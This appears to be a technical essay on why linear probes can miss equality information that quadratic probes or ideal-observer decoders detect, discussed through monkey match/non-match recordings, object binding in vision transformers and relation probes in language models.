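When a linear probe fails to separate "same" from "different", the network may still hold the information. Even if the probe read the right activations and had plenty of training data, its failure has three possible explanations. The network may have lost the information about one of the items, kept both items without comparing them, or compared them and stored the result in a form that a weighted sum cannot read.

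### Three networks on which the probe fails

The coloured shapes can illustrate all three. Let x₁ and x₂ be the colour and shape of the first item, and y₁ and y₂ those of the second, each coded as 1 or −1.

| What the network does | Activations | Balanced accuracy of a trained linear probe | What would reveal sameness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets the second item | x₁, x₂ | 50% | Nothing |
| Keeps both items separately | x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ | 50% | x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ |
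| Reports the colour of matching pairs | x₁ if the items match, otherwise 0 | 50% | The square of the activation |

The network in the last row has compared the items, because its single unit is 1 for two identical blue shapes, −1 for two identical red shapes and 0 for every "different" pair. But the unit averages 0 in both classes, so logistic regression learns a constant output, as it does for the other two networks.

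Probes for the identity of each item would reveal which network forgets. A quadratic probe, which may multiply any two activations or square one, succeeds on both of the other networks and so cannot distinguish them. The interaction term can, because it is zero for the network that keeps the items separate and ½ or −½ on the "same" pairs for the network that reports colour. We have to measure the size of the interaction directly, because it also averages zero in both classes, so a linear probe trained on the residuals would fail too.

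A quadratic probe can also fail when the activations contain equality information. If a unit multiplied the match signal by two unrelated features, recovering the signal would take a product of three activations, and a quadratic probe multiplies at most two.

### Monkeys looking for a remembered picture

Pagan, Simoncelli and Rust (2016) met this problem in *Neural Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, where they analysed recordings from two connected areas of the monkey brain. Inferotemporal cortex, the high-level visual area where repeated pictures evoke weaker responses, sends signals to perirhinal cortex. During the recordings, a monkey saw a target picture, then a sequence of other pictures, and had to look at a dot on the screen when the target reappeared. The two items to compare are the picture in view and the target picture in memory.

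Pagan and colleagues paired each of four pictures in view with each of the same four as the target. This gave sixteen conditions, four of them matches, as in the table of coloured shapes. For each area, they pooled 164 neurons from different sessions and counted spikes between 50 and 220 milliseconds after a picture appeared, before the monkey moved its eyes.

They also balanced the item frequencies by using, in each analysis, the four matches and four of the twelve non-matching conditions, chosen so that every picture appeared once in view and once as the target. In six of the nine possible choices, the non-matching pairs form a single loop through all four pictures, and the best additive score misclassifies one of the eight conditions. In the other three, they form two loops, and it misclassifies two. The best additive score is therefore 83.3% accurate on average. But the study's linear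 decoder, Fisher's linear discriminant, derives its weights from the difference between the class means. Separate encodings would make that difference zero, so the decoder should score about 50%.

For comparison, Pagan and colleagues used a maximum-likelihood decoder, which approximates an ideal observer. It learns each neuron's average spike count in each condition and models the variation around it as Poisson. For each new trial, it computes how likely the observed spikes are under every condition, averages these likelihoods separately over the match and non-match conditions, and picks the class with the higher average.

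The maximum-likelihood decoder did clearly better than the linear decoder on inferotemporal cortex. On perirhinal cortex, the linear decoder did about as well as the maximum-likelihood decoder had on inferotemporal cortex. The dissertation *The Neural Mechanisms Underlying Visual Target Search* (2015) reports that the two areas held the same total amount of match information, but that this information was more linearly separable in perirhinal cortex. The linear decoder's weak result on inferotemporal cortex was therefore not due to a lack of information.

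### What the ideal observer leaves undecided

The maximum-likelihood decoder would also succeed if inferotemporal cortex did not compare the two pictures. Suppose half of the neurons responded only to the picture in view and the other half only to the target. The decoder would identify the condition "picture A in view, picture A as target" from the two halves and classify it as a match because the researcher had listed it as one. It could learn any other list of pairs just as easily.

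A linear decoder could already read part of the match information from inferotemporal cortex. With balanced frequencies, separate encodings could not have supplied that part, so some comparison, or at least some mixing, had happened by this stage. The rest of the match information could be in separate encodings, in interactions like those of the unit that signals colour, or in both.

### From differences in variance to differences in mean

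To explain how perirhinal cortex makes the signal linear, Pagan and colleagues proposed that it squares weighted sums of its input. Two neurons are enough to show the principle. Let one have activity x for the picture in view and the other activity y for the target, with 1 for one picture and −1 for another:

| In view, target | x + y | (x + y)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (match) | 2 | 4 |
| −1, −1 (match) | −2 | 4 |
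| 1, −1 (no match) | 0 | 0 |
| −1, 1 (no match) | 0 | 0 |

The sum averages zero for both matches and non-matches, but its variance is 4 for matches and 0 for non-matches. Squaring the sum turns this difference in variance into a difference in mean, which a linear probe can read.

For a whole population with response vector r, the model computes

f(r) = λ₁(e₁·r)² + λ₂(e₂·r)² + … + m·r + k

and decides by the sign of the result. The vectors eᵢ are the directions that best capture how the two classes differ in their covariances, the λᵢ weight the squares, and m·r preserves whatever a linear decoder could already read. If the responses in each class follow a normal distribution, this is the best possible classifier.

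On the inferotemporal recordings, the model performed better than the linear decoder (p = 0.022), nearly as well as the maximum-likelihood decoder, and about as well as a linear decoder on perirhinal cortex. Pagan, Simoncelli and Rust had earlier fitted squared units after removing the linearly readable part of the signal, in the conference abstract *Maximum Variance Differentiation (MVD) explains the transformation from IT to Perirhinal cortex*. These units also brought a linear decoder close to an ideal observer, which suggests that most of the match information in inferotemporal cortex lies in differences of variance.

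Random mixing explains the change much less well. When Pagan and colleagues replaced the fitted directions with 164 random ones, each followed by a nonlinearity optimised for it, the model performed no better than the linear decoder. Even 1,000 random directions helped only a little, although about 14,000 would reproduce the quadratic classifier exactly. A wide random layer can make equality readable, but here it would need far more units than a layer with suitable weights.

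Perirhinal neurons carry less information than inferotemporal neurons about which picture is in view, and the model also reproduced this change without being fitted to it. But the model does not show where the comparison begins. In the two-neuron example, the encodings are separate, and squaring their sum makes the comparison. The unit that encodes the colour of matching pairs also differs between the classes only in variance, but an earlier stage has already made the comparison, and squaring the unit's output only reformats it.

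All these decoders were tested on new trials of the conditions they were trained on. Pagan and colleagues report that their quadratic model did not generalise well to new conditions, and suspect that sixteen conditions are too few to estimate the covariances. The good linear result in perirhinal cortex may not generalise either, because a linear decoder with 164 weights and eight conditions could succeed by adding up the responses of neurons that each detect one particular match. The recordings therefore show a more readable match signal for these four pictures, but there is no evidence yet that it would extend to a fifth picture.

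The match signal in perirhinal cortex also takes time to become linearly readable. *The Neural Mechanisms Underlying Visual Target Search* shows that a model with no delay of its own can account for this, because the input from inferotemporal cortex changes over time. The delay therefore need not reflect a slow comparison within perirhinal cortex.

### A linear signal one area earlier

A linear decoder can also do well in inferotemporal cortex on a matching task, which suggests that this area does not always leave the last step to perirhinal cortex. In *Inferotemporal cortex multiplexes behaviorally-relevant target match signals and visual representations* (Roth and Rust, 2018), monkeys searched for one of four objects, each of which could appear in five versions that differed in position, size and background. The target stayed the same for blocks of about three minutes. With 204 recorded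 units, a linear decoder distinguished matches from non-matches with 90.9% accuracy. A maximum-likelihood decoder did slightly better on the pooled data (p = 0.022), but not reliably so in either monkey alone.

The signal also correlated with the monkeys' behaviour. Roth and Rust trained the linear decoder on trials that the monkeys got right and tested it on trials they got wrong. Its accuracy fell below chance, so it tended to make the same mistakes as the monkeys. Nobody altered the signal to see whether the behaviour would change.

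Adaptation to a repeated picture is unlikely to explain the preference for matches. The trials did not begin with the target picture, and many more units responded more strongly to matches (49% in one monkey and 42% in the other) than more weakly (18% and 8%). The preference for matches remained when Roth and Rust counted only the first appearance of each object in a trial.

They offer three possible explanations for the contrast with the earlier study. Inferotemporal cortex itself makes object identity linearly readable across changes of position and size, so the comparison may take place there when the task requires such recognition. The repeated pictures in the earlier task may have produced the nonlinear part of the signal. Or the signal in the new task may also have a nonlinear part that only a larger population of neurons would reveal.

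The strength of the target signal may also matter, because a maximum-likelihood decoder can compare the picture with the target only as reliably as it can read both. In Roth and Rust's recordings, target identity affected the responses 0.9 times as much as matching did in one monkey and 0.5 times as much in the other. A decoder that made the comparison itself may therefore have added little to the larger match signal.

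A linear match signal in inferotemporal cortex means that the picture and target signals have already interacted, but not necessarily in that area. Visual and target signals appear there first, and the match signal follows, peaking at about 150 milliseconds. The monkeys respond at about 340 milliseconds, which leaves enough time for the comparison to happen either in inferotemporal cortex or in a higher area, such as prefrontal cortex, that sends the result back. Roth (2018), in *The Neural Mechanisms Underlying Invariant Object Search In V4 And Inferotemporal Cortex*, compared inferotemporal cortex with V4, one stage earlier in the visual pathway. V4 carried less match information, but the task already had large effects on its responses, which suggests that the signals are combined gradually over several stages. Perirhinal cortex may therefore do the final reformatting in one task and have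 little left to do in another. A map of where linear decoding first succeeds would then show a different "site of comparison" for each task.

### Do two patches belong to the same object?

Quadratic probes have also become a tool for studying artificial networks. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, asked whether a vision transformer represents which patches of a photograph belong together. Their probes receive the activations x and y of two patches from one picture and estimate the probability that both patches show the same object. With σ for the logistic function, three of the probes are:

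- Linear: σ(w·x + w·y + b)
- Diagonal quadratic: σ(w₁x₁y₁ + w₂x₂y₂ + … + w_d x_d y_d + b)
- Quadratic: σ(s₁(u₁·x)(u₁·y) + … + s_k(u_k·x)(u_k·y) + b), where each s is 1 or −1

The full quadratic probe measures each patch along k learned directions, where k is much smaller than the number of activations. It multiplies the two patches' measurements for each direction, then adds or subtracts the products. Other probes first assign each patch to an object class or an individual object, then compare the assignments.

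Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The best layer of each model gave the following results with the quadratic probe:

| Model | Depth of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 0.78 | 90.2% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 0.77 | 88.8% |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.82 | 87.5% |
| DINOv2-Small | 1.00 | 86.7% |
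| Trained on ImageNet labels | 0.39 | 84.2% |
| CLIP | 0.65 | 82.9% |
| MAE | 0.13 | 76.3% |

These are ordinary accuracies, so the balanced accuracy for DINOv2-Large could be anywhere from 82%, if every error was on a "same" pair, to 93%, if every error was on a "different" pair. For MAE, the range is 57% to 84%.

On DINOv2-Large, both quadratic probes did much better than the linear one. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents "same object" in a quadratic form, like the products that attention computes.

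### Why the linear probe had to fail

That inference does not hold, because the linear probe would fail on any model. Take a picture with two patches of a dog, d₁ and d₂, and two patches of a ball, b₁ and b₂. If a(x) is the score w·x that a patch contributes, then

[a(d₁) + a(d₂)] + [a(b₁) + a(b₂)] = [a(d₁) + a(b₁)] + [a(d₂) + a(b₂)].

The left side is the sum of the scores of two "same" pairs, and the right side is the sum of the scores of two "different" pairs. By the argument about four pairs, no threshold classifies all four correctly.

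Attention does not help the probe here. It lets a dog patch's activations depend on the whole picture, but the patch still has only one vector, which enters every pair unchanged. Even if a model had a perfect unit for object identity, 1 on the dog and −1 on the ball, a linear probe could not read from it whether two patches belong to the same object. Lepori and colleagues' probes were more likely to succeed, because an object's partner changed from picture to picture and the object's activations could change with it, whereas a patch in Li and colleagues' photographs has 1,368 possible partners in the same picture.

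A linear probe can also score well without any information about which patches belong together. Suppose sky fills half of a picture and a hundred small objects of equal size share the rest. A weighted sum that detects sky can output "same" when both patches are sky and "different" otherwise. It is wrong only on pairs within a small object, about 0.25% of all pairs, whereas always outputting "different" is wrong on about 25%. The gap between the linear and the quadratic probe therefore depends partly on the layout of the photographs and does not measure how the model stores object identity.

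### What the quadratic probe does show

The quadratic result shows that patch vectors contain information about which patches belong together, in a form that a dot product can use. An attention head scores two positions by the same kind of product, so the next layer could use this information in a single step.

A quadratic probe can succeed even if the model has not worked out which patches belong to the same object, because the probe can compare the patch vectors itself. Two patches of one object often have similar colours and textures and lie close together, so the probe could often be right even if each vector recorded only its own patch's appearance and position.

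Li and colleagues have some evidence that the models group patches into objects. The quadratic probe did better than the comparison of object classes, so it does not rely only on broad categories such as "car". MAE scored far below the other models although it is also a large vision transformer, so the architecture alone does not produce a strong signal. But all seven models were pretrained, and pretraining can make texture or category easier to compare without teaching a model to group patches into objects.

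Li and colleagues also tested a picture with four identical cars. They subtracted the vectors for corresponding patches of two cars, expecting the shared appearance to cancel and leave a label for the individual car. The differences formed a distinct cluster for each car. However, the cars were in different places, and Li and colleagues count any effect of position as part of the label. A network that only recorded where each patch was could produce similar clusters. Position seems to matter, because the probe separated similar red cars best in the middle layers and increasingly grouped them together in later layers, where position was also harder to decode.

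Running the network on one item at a time would be a useful control here too. With the rest of the picture blank, the quadratic probe could use only each patch's own appearance and position, so any additional accuracy on the full picture would have to come from context.

### Shuffling the grouping signal

To see whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues altered it at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They treated the part of each patch vector that the quadratic probe reads as its binding vector. In one test they shuffled these vectors among the patches of a picture. In another they moved each one towards the average for its object, using the correct outlines of the objects. They then retrained classifiers to divide the pictures into categories (semantic segmentation) or individual objects (instance segmentation), and measured how well the predicted regions overlapped with the true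 ones:

| Change to the binding vectors | Semantic overlap | Instance overlap | DINO training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 35.1% | 0.618 |
| Half shuffled | 41.0% | 31.4% | 0.659 |
| All shuffled | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.675 |
| Moved halfway to the object's average | 44.9% | 36.4% | – |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.6% | 37.0% | – |

Shuffling made everything worse, including the loss that DINOv2 was trained to minimise, so later computations depend on something in these vectors. That may not be the grouping, because the same directions may also carry colour, texture or position, which shuffling scrambles too. Shuffling an equally large set of other directions would show how much damage to expect from any such disturbance. The gain in instance overlap from averaging is easier to explain, because the averages contain the correct outlines, which the retrained classifier can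 use. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance.

They also found that patches attend somewhat more to patches that the probe assigns to the same object. The correlations in two middle layers were 0.16 and 0.20, which explain at most 4% of the variance in attention. Attention to patches that merely look similar could produce correlations of that size.

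### Quadratic probes for words

The same choice of probe arises for relations between words. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, object to the common practice of joining two word vectors end to end, partly because experiments in other fields found that it captures interactions poorly. A linear probe on joined vectors has a stricter limit because its score is additive. "Animal" is the category of "dog" and "vehicle" is the category of "car", but swapping the categories makes both pairs wrong. An additive score cannot separate the two correct pairs from the two wrong ones, for the same reason that it cannot detect equality. The probe's failure therefore doesn't show whether a language model has learned such relations.

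Cao and colleagues instead use a bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of all pairwise products between the entries of their vectors. This is a reasonable way to measure whether the vectors contain the information needed to recognise a relation. But if the two words come from different sentences, the model never processes them together, so the probe does the whole comparison.

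Such probes can also memorise far more. For vectors with 1,000 entries, a bilinear probe can have a million weights, while a linear probe on the joined vectors has 2,000. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier study of word categories that used a probe with a hidden layer, which can also compare the words itself. Its accuracy was above 90% when only the category word was new, but below 60% when both words were new.
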